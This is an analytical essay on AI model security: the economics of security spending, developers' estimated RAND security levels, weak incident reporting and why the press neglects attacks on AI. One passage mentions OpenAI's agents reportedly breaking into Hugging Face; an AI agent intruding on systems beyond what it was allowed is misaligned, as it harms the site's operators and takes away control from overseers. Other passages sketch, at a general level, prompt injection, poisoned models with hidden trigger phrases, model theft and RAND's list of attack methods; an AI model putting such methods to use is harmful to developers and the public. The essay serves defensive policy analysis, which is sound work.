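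The same arithmetic can represent the cost of moving first. If every dollar spent on security also lost the company a dollar in sales through delay, it would spend $216 million, the same amount as if half of all thefts went unnoticed. With both problems, it would spend $124 million and leave a risk of 17.9%. The lost sales matter less to society than to the company, because many of those customers would buy from a competitor.

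In this model, outside pressure could lead companies to spend more on security. Legal liability would make a company bear more of the loss from a theft, and a duty to report thefts would make them harder to hide. If every developer had to meet the same standard, each would lose fewer sales by slowing down.

However, a firm can spend far less than its expected loss without neglecting security. Gordon and Loeb found that with this version of *S(z)* a firm should never spend more than 25% of the loss it would expect without extra security. The developer in the example spends about 17%. The best amount for society is $1.31 billion, because each dollar beyond that prevents less than a dollar of damage. Even that is less than 7% of the $20 billion that society would otherwise expect to lose.

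### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb admitted that firms have no simple way to work out the probabilities, so a company could easily produce a low figure and believe it. Their finding that the best amount to spend rises with the loss depends less on the particular numbers. It holds whenever extra spending always helps, but helps less and less. A company that ignores part of the loss will therefore spend too little under a wide range of assumptions, though the shortfall may be very different from the one in the table.

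The limits on spending as a share of the expected loss are less general. A second formula in the same paper raises the limit from 25% to about 37%, and with looser assumptions the right amount to spend can come close to the whole expected loss. Under the second formula, some information is also too exposed to be worth protecting. In one example, a firm with $400,000 at stake should spend money on security only if the chance of a successful attack is between roughly 10% and 70%. An AI developer might reasonably decide that a model's architecture is too exposed to be worth protecting if hundreds of employees already know it.

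Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or national assets. They assumed that a firm is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, which is unrealistic if the gamble could include a stolen AI model that helps someone start a pandemic. People who would rather take the certain loss than risk a disaster would want to spend more on security, so on this point the $1.31 billion is probably too low.

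In the model, a firm can also buy security in arbitrarily small amounts. But some protections, such as a redesigned data centre, require a large investment and may provide no benefit if left half finished. Gordon and Loeb note that if such fixed costs are large enough, the firm won't invest at all. A company may therefore make small improvements for years without ever starting the expensive measures it would need to stop an attack by a state.

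Attackers in Gordon and Loeb's original model don't react to what the firm does. Gordon and Loeb later included externalities in a model with two other researchers, and *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended both versions to cover, among other things, attacks that a defence diverts to other targets. Diversion matters for AI because several companies have AI models of similar ability. A thief who fails at one company can try the next, so the first company's spending protects it more than society. One developer's excellent security may therefore achieve little unless the others improve too.

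Farrow and Szanton also looked at court cases to judge how far the law makes firms pay for losses they cause others. If courts made a developer pay for all the harm a thief did with its model, the developer's loss would equal society's, and it would choose the $1.31 billion on its own. But a victim would have to show that the attacker had used a stolen model and that the developer's carelessness had allowed the theft. That seems hard when even the developer may not know about the theft.

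### The cost of moving first

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The new version is an unusually direct example of Brundage's point about moving first. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company no longer commits itself to RAND's SL4 and now only recommends it for the whole industry.

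Anthropic's reason was that if it slowed down to add protections and other developers did not, it might fall behind and less responsible companies might take the lead. In the policy, Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing security measures and promised to try to match a competitor's more effective ones if it could do so at a similar cost. If every developer made only that promise, each could wait indefinitely for the others to act first.

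Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, even though a company that wants to save money has an obvious reason to blame its competitors. They note that Anthropic's old policy also had an escape clause, in a footnote, in case rivals did less. They add that if Anthropic believes its own argument, it should campaign harder for regulation. A strict promise by one company can also discourage honesty about the danger. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that its models had reached the abilities that would trigger expensive measures.

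Much of what companies lose to strict security is probably working time. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that dividing up information as strictly as most secret US government programmes do would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. She also said that top engineers don't want to move to the desert to work next to a data centre. Thiergart co-leads a group trying to make SL5 possible, so she has little reason to exaggerate these obstacles.

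Companies may be avoiding security spending whose total cost nobody has measured well. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on Anthropic's security team. About a year later, Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo, who had both worked on RAND's study of model weights, reported in *The AI Security Landscape* that many developers were worried about the cost of reaching SL3, SL4 or SL5. They said that they had done only preliminary work on the costs and that the trade-off with productivity needed proper study.

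### How secure developers are

Developers say little in public about how well they could withstand particular attackers, so most estimates come from specialists who know the companies. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, which would mean they were not yet safe from every well-resourced criminal group. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3. She added that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some others were much further behind.

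*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, puts frontier developers broadly at SL3 but also mentions some SL4 measures. For example, Anthropic lets only approved software run on some of its systems and limits how fast data can leave its network, although SL4 calls for hardware to enforce that limit.

These averages hide differences between companies. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post comparing their claims, guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. It accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 but calls that level inadequate. Elon Musk's xAI said it could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its critical model information, a claim the post considers very implausible.

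These judgements all come from outsiders, and most come from people who want companies to do more. But they are fairly consistent, and they suggest that developers improved by perhaps half a level in about two years. Attackers also improved. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company therefore has to keep improving just to stay at SL3.

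An average level of SL3 also doesn't rule out simple mistakes. In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally published source code for one of its products, and an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into the company's restricted Mythos Preview model.

A low security level doesn't prove that a company spends too little, because the higher levels may be impossible for now. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says that SL5 is not currently achievable, and RAND thought some of the necessary research might take five years. SL4 is a better test of whether companies spend too little. Thiergart said that SL5, unlike SL4 and the levels below it, requires coordination across industry and government. If she is right, a rich company could work towards SL4 on its own, and Anthropic's reluctance to promise it probably has more to do with competition than with technology.

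### How far self-interest goes

Brundage's critics could reply that developers already have plenty of reasons to protect their models. Lahav and Nevo, who want much stronger security, agree that there is a "strong commercial case" for it. OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its March 2026 funding round. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. Anthropic warned them that states, criminals or its own employees might get hold of its models and other intellectual property, and that spies might apply for jobs under false identities.

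Valuations like these could change the worked example. If news of a theft lowered the value of a $1 trillion company by 5%, its shareholders would lose $50 billion. The company would then want to spend $1.31 billion on security out of self-interest alone. It could also afford that much. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, about a hundred times that amount.

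This is a serious objection, but it depends on investors finding out about the theft and caring about it. The warning in the prospectus is weak evidence that they would, since companies routinely list every risk they can think of before selling shares. The shareholders' $50 billion also would not include the harm the thief did to other people.

Model theft also differs from most theft because the owner still has the model. The company's loss depends on what the thief does with the copy. A competitor that sold cheap access to it could take many of the company's customers, while an intelligence agency that used it to break into foreign ministries might take none. The company would probably have replaced the model with a better one within a year or so anyway. It therefore has a much stronger interest in stopping the competitor than the spies, though the spies may do more harm to everyone else.

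States are also harder to stop. Suppose each dollar buys a tenth as much protection against them as in the earlier example, and a theft would again cost the company $5 billion and society $50 billion. The company would spend $414 million and accept a 28% risk, while society would want it to spend $3.47 billion and cut the risk to 8.9%. Ladish, who didn't use a formula, similarly thought that companies' own incentives might take them to SL3, and some to SL4, but that they were very unlikely to reach SL5 without heavy government involvement.

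Developers have more self-interest in preventing some kinds of tampering than others. Thiergart warned that a rival state might secretly sabotage a model so that it performed badly and wasted the developer's resources. The developer would bear much of that loss, so it has a strong reason to prevent such sabotage, provided it can detect the tampering. If an attacker plants a hidden flaw that harms only certain users, more of the loss falls on other people.

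Even an owner with strong reasons to protect something may depend on others with weaker ones. Ladish described how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. They first broke into the less secure of the many companies working on the aircraft, then used that access to reach others. AI developers also rely on contractors, cloud providers and software suppliers, which would lose much less than the developer if someone stole a model through their systems.

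Developers also depend on each other's security. Anthropic said in its prospectus that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If a major theft had the same effect, one company's carelessness would also harm companies that had been careful. Those companies would then have a selfish reason to support security rules that bind their competitors, even if they were unwilling to adopt the same measures alone.

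## Why the press and the public notice other AI risks first

Developers might spend more on security if the public pressed them to, but the press and the public pay more attention to other AI risks. This is partly because attacks on AI systems are hard to see and few people record them. Competition from other issues, a confusing name and a split between two professions probably contribute. Attacks on AI may also get modest attention because they have done only modest harm.

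### Attacks without visible victims

Stealing a model's weights changes nothing for the developer's customers, and a poisoned model may also look normal. If an attacker corrupted a bank's loan model so that it favoured applications containing a certain phrase, the applicants who lost out would probably never learn why.

News coverage of ordinary hacking suggests that more visible attacks get more attention. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project, compares its records of politically significant incidents with reports in leading EU news outlets. Its *EU Media Reporting Tracker* found that the outlets reported only 6% of the incidents recorded since January 2023. Denial-of-service attacks, which typically knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, made up 15% of the recorded operations but 30% of those in the news. Data theft got less coverage relative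 to its share of the records, although an earlier edition of the tracker (Borrett, 2023) pointed out that it often does more economic and social damage. On average, articles appeared eight months after an incident began, and in the slowest case about nine years after.

The tracker leaves out paywalled articles and hacks with no political dimension, and it doesn't separate attacks on AI from other attacks. Editors may also like covering denial-of-service attacks because they are easy to explain.

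Some attacks on AI have been highly visible. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abuse, and within a day it was posting abuse itself. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, later asked 28 organisations which attack on their AI would affect them most. Ten chose data poisoning, more than any other attack, and the researchers suspected that Tay's fame was one reason. One financial technology company mentioned Tay by name.

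Attacks on AI can therefore attract attention when the result is public and embarrassing, though model theft is more likely to stay hidden. Prompt injection could easily produce more incidents like Tay, since a hijacked assistant might insult a customer or send money to a stranger.

### Few records of attacks

Reporters who want to write about attacks on AI systems have little to draw on. In the position paper *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues compared nine databases of AI incidents and flaws as they stood in June 2025. Only one dealt exclusively with AI security. Six included attacks that use AI, and one of those contained only deepfakes. Five relied on public material such as research papers and news reports. Because much of their information comes from journalists, these databases contain little about attacks that the press has missed.

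Anyone may report an incident to the AI Incident Database or to AIAAIC, a similar collection, but according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), reporting is voluntary and neither database offers an incentive to report.

Existing reporting systems are poorly suited to AI security because forms for AI accidents centre on harm. The OECD's common format has 29 fields, covering matters such as who was harmed and how, but Bieringer and colleagues found none about the attacker. A company that caught an intruder copying its model before anyone had used the copy would have to leave much of the form blank.

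Cybersecurity has a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), that gives each known software flaw a number. It works best for a specific bug in software that outsiders can inspect. AI developers usually keep their models secret, so outsiders can't easily confirm a flaw. The same weakness may affect nearly every model, and there may be no reliable fix. An attacker can also succeed with thousands of slightly different inputs, which would overwhelm any system that required a detailed report on each. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to oversee reporting in order to learn which weaknesses attackers actually exploit.

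Many AI companies don't invite outsiders to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Those that did were much more likely to accept reports of prompt injection than of jailbreaks.

A company that has been attacked may also fear lawsuits or regulators if it talks. In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a new forum for discussing threats with infrastructure companies, without the liability protections its predecessor had offered. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat information, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies silent. His comments appear in Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing,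 Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

Reporting can be mandatory without frightening people. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes European aviation, where the rules require reports of certain events but also remove identifying details and avoid punishing the people who report them.

Records of attacks on AI systems improved in 2026. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. In May, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced more than 20 new case studies, monthly updates and a first rapid report on an emerging incident. MITRE also set up a scheme for sharing real incidents, but *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (MITRE, 2024) describes it as a source of anonymised data for trusted contributors,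 so it is of little use to reporters. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published a process for sharing information about AI incidents, but taking part is voluntary. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, still describes efforts to catalogue those flaws as fragmented.

European law goes somewhat further. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028. Pustozerova and colleagues also note that providers must report a break-in only if it leads to harm. A provider that removed an intruder before any harm occurred would have nothing to report under that article. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents separately, to the EU's AI Office.

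Better records of attacks on AI might change news coverage less than their supporters hope. EuRepoC already has a database of cyber incidents, yet the outlets it tracks did not report 94% of them. A register of attacks on AI would probably help most with incidents that already make good stories. For example, a reporter could write that an attack was the fifth of its kind that year instead of treating it as a one-off.

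### Competition from other AI issues

AI issues compete for the same reporters and limited public interest. A translator who loses her job to AI can give an interview, parents can read what a chatbot wrote to their child, reporters can show a deepfake, and a household can see its electricity bill rise and blame a new data centre. The security of model weights has no obvious connection to daily life.

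Public records of AI incidents show a similar pattern. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database to vendors and found that most concerned content safety, such as harmful or false output. Vendors and academics concentrated more on technical flaws. Since the database draws on news reports, it may partly reflect what reporters find interesting rather than what happens most often.

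But a risk can get attention even if it is remote from daily life, as human extinction is for most people. In September 2026, Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complained that the only two opinions being heard were that AI has a good chance of killing everyone and that such warnings are marketing. This is a columnist's impression, but it fits the reaction that July to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* attributed the attention to the break-in to science-fiction themes of an AI going rogue.

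A dramatic story may attract as much coverage as one with a personal connection to readers. Spies stealing a powerful AI would make a dramatic story, so competition for attention alone can't explain why AI security gets less coverage. Reporters would still need to find out about the theft before they could cover it.

Popular issues can also draw attention to neglected ones. Someone who worries about hackers using AI has good reason to ask whether those hackers could steal a better model.

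### One name for two concerns

The connection between attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI is easy to miss when people use the same name for both. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 87% of respondents identified "AI-related vulnerabilities" as the fastest-growing cyber risk of the previous year. The Forum discussed the result as a matter of AI security, but respondents could just as well have been thinking of hackers who use AI.

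The US government has mixed the two as well. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre to share "AI-security threat information". In February 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre would probably deal with sophisticated phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords), autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Only the last is a weakness in AI itself. The centre had no launch date at the time.

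In July the White House announced a group that would bring AI developers together with essential services and share information about software flaws that advanced AI systems had found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The officials behind it were worried about banks, hospitals and energy networks, but a reader could easily take the announcement as progress on protecting AI models.

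AI-enabled attacks may also take up the time of people who could be securing AI. Big Technology reported that by November 2026 some cybersecurity professionals were calling the previous month "Black October" because AI was revealing flaws faster than many could fix them.

It is hard to tell how much attention AI security loses by being confused with AI-enabled attacks. Officials often separate the two, since US federal documents mention AI security far more often than AI-enabled attacks. Some work also serves both purposes, because a developer that patches its servers protects its model weights whatever its reason for patching. A pollster could measure the confusion by asking people whether they worry about "AI security" and then asking for an example. If most described a hacker using a chatbot, the share who said they worry would be a poor measure of concern for protecting AI.

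### Two professions

Reporters often rely on specialists to explain technical risks, but few specialists understand both cybersecurity and AI models. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, speaking at each to a developer of machine-learning models and someone responsible for security, who in small organisations could be the same person. All 28 said that the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only five had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools.

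Microsoft researchers interviewed organisations about attacks on machine learning. One security analyst was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the popular software for building models already resisted such attacks. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so the average organisation in 2020 was probably even less prepared.

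Two later surveys suggest that knowledge of security affects how much people worry. In one, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 people who worked with AI. About 82% said they knew about machine learning, but only 34.5% said they knew about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. Those who knew about such attacks were more concerned about them. Participants also tended to confuse attacks with accidents.

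Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that concern about attacks on AI was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. They surveyed only 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference. The result for work experience in machine learning narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so the contrast between the two groups may be due to the small sample. Worry may also lead people to seek security training, rather than the training making them worried.

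People in AI safety and cybersecurity also use the word "incident" differently. In AI safety, it usually means that an AI system was involved in some harm. In cybersecurity, an intrusion can count as an incident even if it hasn't yet harmed anyone. Bieringer and colleagues add that practitioners often don't distinguish copying a model's file from distillation, although the two need different defences. They also cite evidence that each team tends to assume security is another team's job.

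Law and policy have been similarly divided. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey (2021) wrote that people had treated AI as outside existing legal frameworks for too long. He thought general cybersecurity rules should cover AI as they cover other software, but should mention it explicitly for a while because many people might not realise the rules applied.

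The split between AI safety researchers and security specialists was still visible in September 2026. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry malware in 2017, complained that many accounts of AI catastrophe, including those from leading AI companies, ignore how hackers behave and what they can do. The Greek news site enikos.gr (2026) included his remarks in its summary of a Politico report. A journalist that month might have heard about runaway AI from safety researchers and about patching from security specialists, without either group mentioning stolen model weights.

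This effect on the press is speculative, because none of these surveys included news coverage. The professions may also be working more closely together. MITRE's project to expand ATLAS drew on banks, security companies and Microsoft, among others.

### Whether attention matches the harm

These explanations matter less if AI security already gets as much attention as it deserves. Journalists and voters have good reason to focus on things that hurt people, and the documented harm from attacks on AI is small. Pustozerova and colleagues want better reporting of such attacks, but they acknowledge that researchers have written extensively about them and documented relatively few in real operations. Attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers because these methods are cheaper and more reliable than elaborate attacks on a model.

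In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 17.3% of participants had seen someone get around an AI system or workflow, but only five of the 139 described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of those five reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. With so few reported attacks, an editor who has only one security reporter may be right to assign her to ransomware.

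Ordinary cyberattacks have done limited damage compared with other disasters. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of GovAI noted that NotPetya, possibly the most expensive cyberattack in history, cost $10 billion. Other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. By November 2026 criminals had used AI against hundreds of financial targets, but Big Technology acknowledged that no hack had brought down a cornerstone institution.

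The public has also heard exaggerated warnings before. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces American predictions made from 1991 to 2016 of a catastrophic cyberattack on physical infrastructure. Government officials drove most of the concern, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* suggests that some advocates used such scenarios out of frustration at how little attention they thought the threat received. Campaigners for AI security have the same motive to exaggerate, so reporters are right to ask them for evidence.

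Attackers' preference for simple methods is a good argument against alarm over elaborate attacks on models, but a weaker one against concern about theft, because a thief can use phishing to get the password to a server that holds model weights. Grosse and colleagues also did their survey before companies began giving AI agents access to email and payments.

People may have overestimated spectacular cyberattacks and underestimated quiet ones, and model theft is usually quiet. Lawson and Middleton report a common criticism that officials watching for a cyber Pearl Harbor were focused on the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election, partly by stealing and leaking emails. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), the researchers called continued use of such scenarios "a dangerous distraction".

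Defenders of AI security can also reply that a lack of reports is weak evidence when detection and disclosure are poor. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told Transformer that language models are so new that no database of their risks exists, and that people might feel safer than they are. A simple calculation shows when silence is reassuring. Let *p* be the chance that any one theft becomes public, and *n* the number of thefts. If each comes to light independently, then

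chance that the public hears of none = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose someone starts out thinking that ten thefts and no thefts are equally likely, and then hears of none.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Chance of hearing nothing after ten thefts | Revised chance that ten thefts happened |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 37% |

Silence practically rules out ten thefts in the first case, but should make her only somewhat less worried in the second. A cyber Pearl Harbor would have been impossible to hide, so 25 years without one was good evidence that the warnings were wrong. The 5% row is probably closer to the truth for theft by a state, because RAND's interviewees said many such attacks had stayed secret. Criminals are more likely to reveal themselves, because they often have to sell what they steal or demand a ransom.

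A lack of reported thefts could mean that thefts are kept secret or that none have happened. Possible secrecy is therefore a better reason to collect data than to adopt any particular security budget.

Companies could start by measuring how often they miss intruders. A developer could hire testers to break into its network without warning its security staff. If the staff caught 4 of 20 test break-ins and 3 real ones over the same period, the total number of real break-ins might be around 15. That estimate would be too low if real spies hid better than the testers.

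Investigators could also offer confidential inspections to a random sample of companies, instead of relying on volunteers. If companies with good monitoring had found many more attacks than similar companies with poor monitoring, the low public count would look like a failure to detect them. If thorough inspections found almost nothing, the case that attention is proportionate would be much stronger. If companies were then legally required to report break-ins, including those that had not yet caused harm, the reports would show whether attacks were becoming more common. They would need to include when each break-in began, when the company found it and what it cost.

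Counting attacks still wouldn't show whether the press treats them fairly compared with other AI risks. To find out, researchers would need to compare incidents that did similar damage but differed in visibility. If coverage depended mainly on harm, a hidden theft would get about as much coverage, once it became public, as an equally costly deepfake fraud. EuRepoC's figures on denial-of-service attacks and data theft suggest that coverage of ordinary hacking doesn't depend mainly on harm.

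## Research institutes and forums that pressed the issue

Attacks on AI systems have caused little visible harm, so people calling for more attention to AI security had to rely on laboratory results, forecasts and expert judgement. Their first reports made similar complaints and had few traceable effects. RAND's work on securing model weights had more effect, probably because it gave companies a scale for rating their own security.

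### Early warnings

Marcus Comiter, a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, wrote one of the early warnings for policymakers. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) described attacks on AI as an obscure problem that only a tiny part of computer science was studying. In its main example, someone sticks a few pieces of tape on a stop sign and a self-driving car mistakes the sign for a green light. The tape would cost about $1.50, and the attacker wouldn't need a computer. The manufacturer couldn't simply patch the flaw, because it comes from the way the AI learns patterns from data.

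Comiter proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules for companies that handle card payments. Before adopting AI, an organisation would consider whether the risk of attack made it unsuitable for the job. It would then harden its datasets and models, watch for intruders and write a response plan. It would also record which systems used the same data, so that if someone poisoned a dataset, staff would know at once which other systems to check. Regulators would make compliance mandatory for government agencies, their AI suppliers and high-risk private uses such as self-driving cars, and optional for everyone else.

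Comiter expected companies to complain about the burden or to argue that their own products weren't high-risk. He also noticed a conflict with another goal of AI policy, checking systems for bias. People who do this often want developers to publish their data and methods, which would also help attackers. He suggested that a trusted third party could do the checking in private.

There is little sign that Comiter's proposal had much effect. In interviews that Microsoft researchers published the next year, most organisations still knew little about attacks on machine learning. The EU's AI Act later set special rules for high-risk uses, as he had wanted, but that doesn't show he influenced it.

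The Belfer Center report's vocabulary may not have helped it draw attention to the issue. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the report "pretty decent" in Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019). But he pointed out that specialists called attacks on AI systems "adversarial learning", and that anyone who looked up "AI attack" would find nothing.

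The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a more powerful body that Congress had set up in 2018, took up the subject next. Its chairs invited ideas from outside, and Waltzman and Szayna (2019) responded with *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, which urged the national security community to deal with those threats before anything else. The commission largely accepted their diagnosis. In *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, it said that with rare exceptions engineers had treated protecting AI systems as "an afterthought" and that research on the problem was underfunded. It cited the Microsoft interviews as evidence.

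The commission asked all government agencies to work out how attackers might target their AI systems. It also wanted dedicated red teams, groups of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and suggested that agencies share them because few people had the skills. However, attacks on AI were only one of the five threats in the chapter. The other four were propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, cyberattacks and biotechnology, which mainly involved adversaries using AI against something else.

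Congress generally listened to the commission. *AI Security*, an article on the commission's work, credits it with more than 19 recommendations in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. But Congress passed that act before the commission published its final report, so the act is weak evidence that the remarks about an afterthought had any effect.

In July 2022, researchers at Stanford and Georgetown brought together security staff from industry, academics, lawyers and government officials. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), came out the following April and explained why the usual practice of finding and patching software flaws works badly for AI. To fix a flaw, a developer may have to retrain the model, which costs money and can make it worse at its ordinary work. People may also disagree about whether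 a flaw exists. If a facial recognition system fails to identify someone wearing sunglasses, that person may be attacking the system or may just be protecting their eyes from the sun.

Most participants endorsed 11 recommendations, nearly all of them modest. They recommended that organisations cover AI in their existing security programmes and share information about attacks. Agencies should explain how their existing cybersecurity rules apply to AI, and governments should pay for open-source security tools and for facilities to test models. The group saw no need to amend the laws against hacking.

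Participants avoided sweeping proposals partly because most known attacks had taken place in research settings, and nobody wanted to raise a false alarm. Jim Dempsey, one of the organisers, recalls in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (2023) that when he asked whether the danger was merely theoretical, those from industry and government all said it was real. Some added that attackers didn't yet need to target the AI because they had so many easier ways into computer systems.

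The report came out within weeks of GPT-4's release and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Dempsey complained that people were preoccupied with language models and had recently written little about attacks on AI. Andrew Lohn, another organiser, told an interviewer that there hadn't been "enough policymaker attention on the risks of AI being hacked", according to CSET.

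Some of what the group recommended later happened. MITRE expanded its catalogue of attacks on AI, and CISA published a voluntary process for sharing information about AI incidents. Both organisations employed people who had worked on the 2023 report, so the group may have influenced these decisions through them. But those people were already working on the problem, and their employers might have done the same without a workshop.

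These papers, published between 2019 and 2023, all found that organisations were adopting AI faster than they were learning to protect it. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, likewise said that too many adopters were "oblivious". The repetition suggests that the earlier warnings had not reached the people who bought and built the systems. The proposed remedies also grew milder, from Comiter's mandatory compliance to clearer guidance on existing rules. Milder proposals are easier for officials to accept, but stronger ones might have attracted more attention by provoking public argument.

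### RAND's work on model weights

RAND published an interim report on model weights in 2023 and the final one in May 2024. Its researchers chose a much narrower subject than earlier authors, leaving aside AI in cars and lending to consider only how thieves might steal the most capable models. They hoped to give companies and policymakers a shared understanding of which attackers a given set of measures would stop. Without it, a company's security team might rely on its own untested view of the threat when making decisions that affected the whole public.

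RAND's researchers listed an attack method if they found that someone had used it successfully in the real world. They also included methods that several experts said they knew from secret cases, and a few new ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely. The final list had 38 methods in nine categories.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
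| Getting hold of passwords and accounts | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Planting a backdoor in a security product |
| Going around the security system | 3 | Finding a less well protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Reaching isolated data and networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
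| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking in through a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting a spy hired |

Only five of the 38 methods are specific to AI. This probably helped RAND's case with security professionals, who had dismissed attacks on machine learning as futuristic but already knew about bribery and stolen passwords. The experts agreed that insiders were a serious danger and that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

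The researchers rated each method by the chance that a single operation would succeed. A state can try many times, so its overall chance may be much higher. If one operation had a 20% chance, ten independent operations would have about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

RAND built its security levels from these ratings, and the scale is the part of its work that others adopted. Specialists now mostly use RAND's terms when they argue about how secure developers are. Jeffrey Ladish used the scale in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, three months before the final report. Google DeepMind has claimed to meet SL2. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, and Lisa Thiergart's group is trying to make SL5 possible.

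The companies had helped write those terms. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier developers and another four had worked at one. The report also met an existing need. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in 2023 that tied stricter protections to more capable models, and they needed a way to specify how strict the protections should be. Anthropic's "ASL-3" is different from RAND's SL3, because Anthropic bases its AI Safety Levels on what a model can do, while RAND bases its levels on who might try to steal it.

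Companies can use the terms for security levels without providing the protection they describe, as Anthropic did when it stopped promising to reach SL4 on its own. The scale made that retreat easy to see, since a company that had promised only "strong security" could have weakened its plans without changing its wording. Legislators could also use the levels by requiring SL3 for models above a certain capability, but they would still need inspectors, because outsiders can't see most of the measures that a level requires.

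### Protecting know-how

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. RAND's researchers had earlier left these ideas out because they are harder to guard than the models themselves. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, advances in such techniques halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer that stole two years of a rival's ideas could do the same work with an eighth of the computing power.

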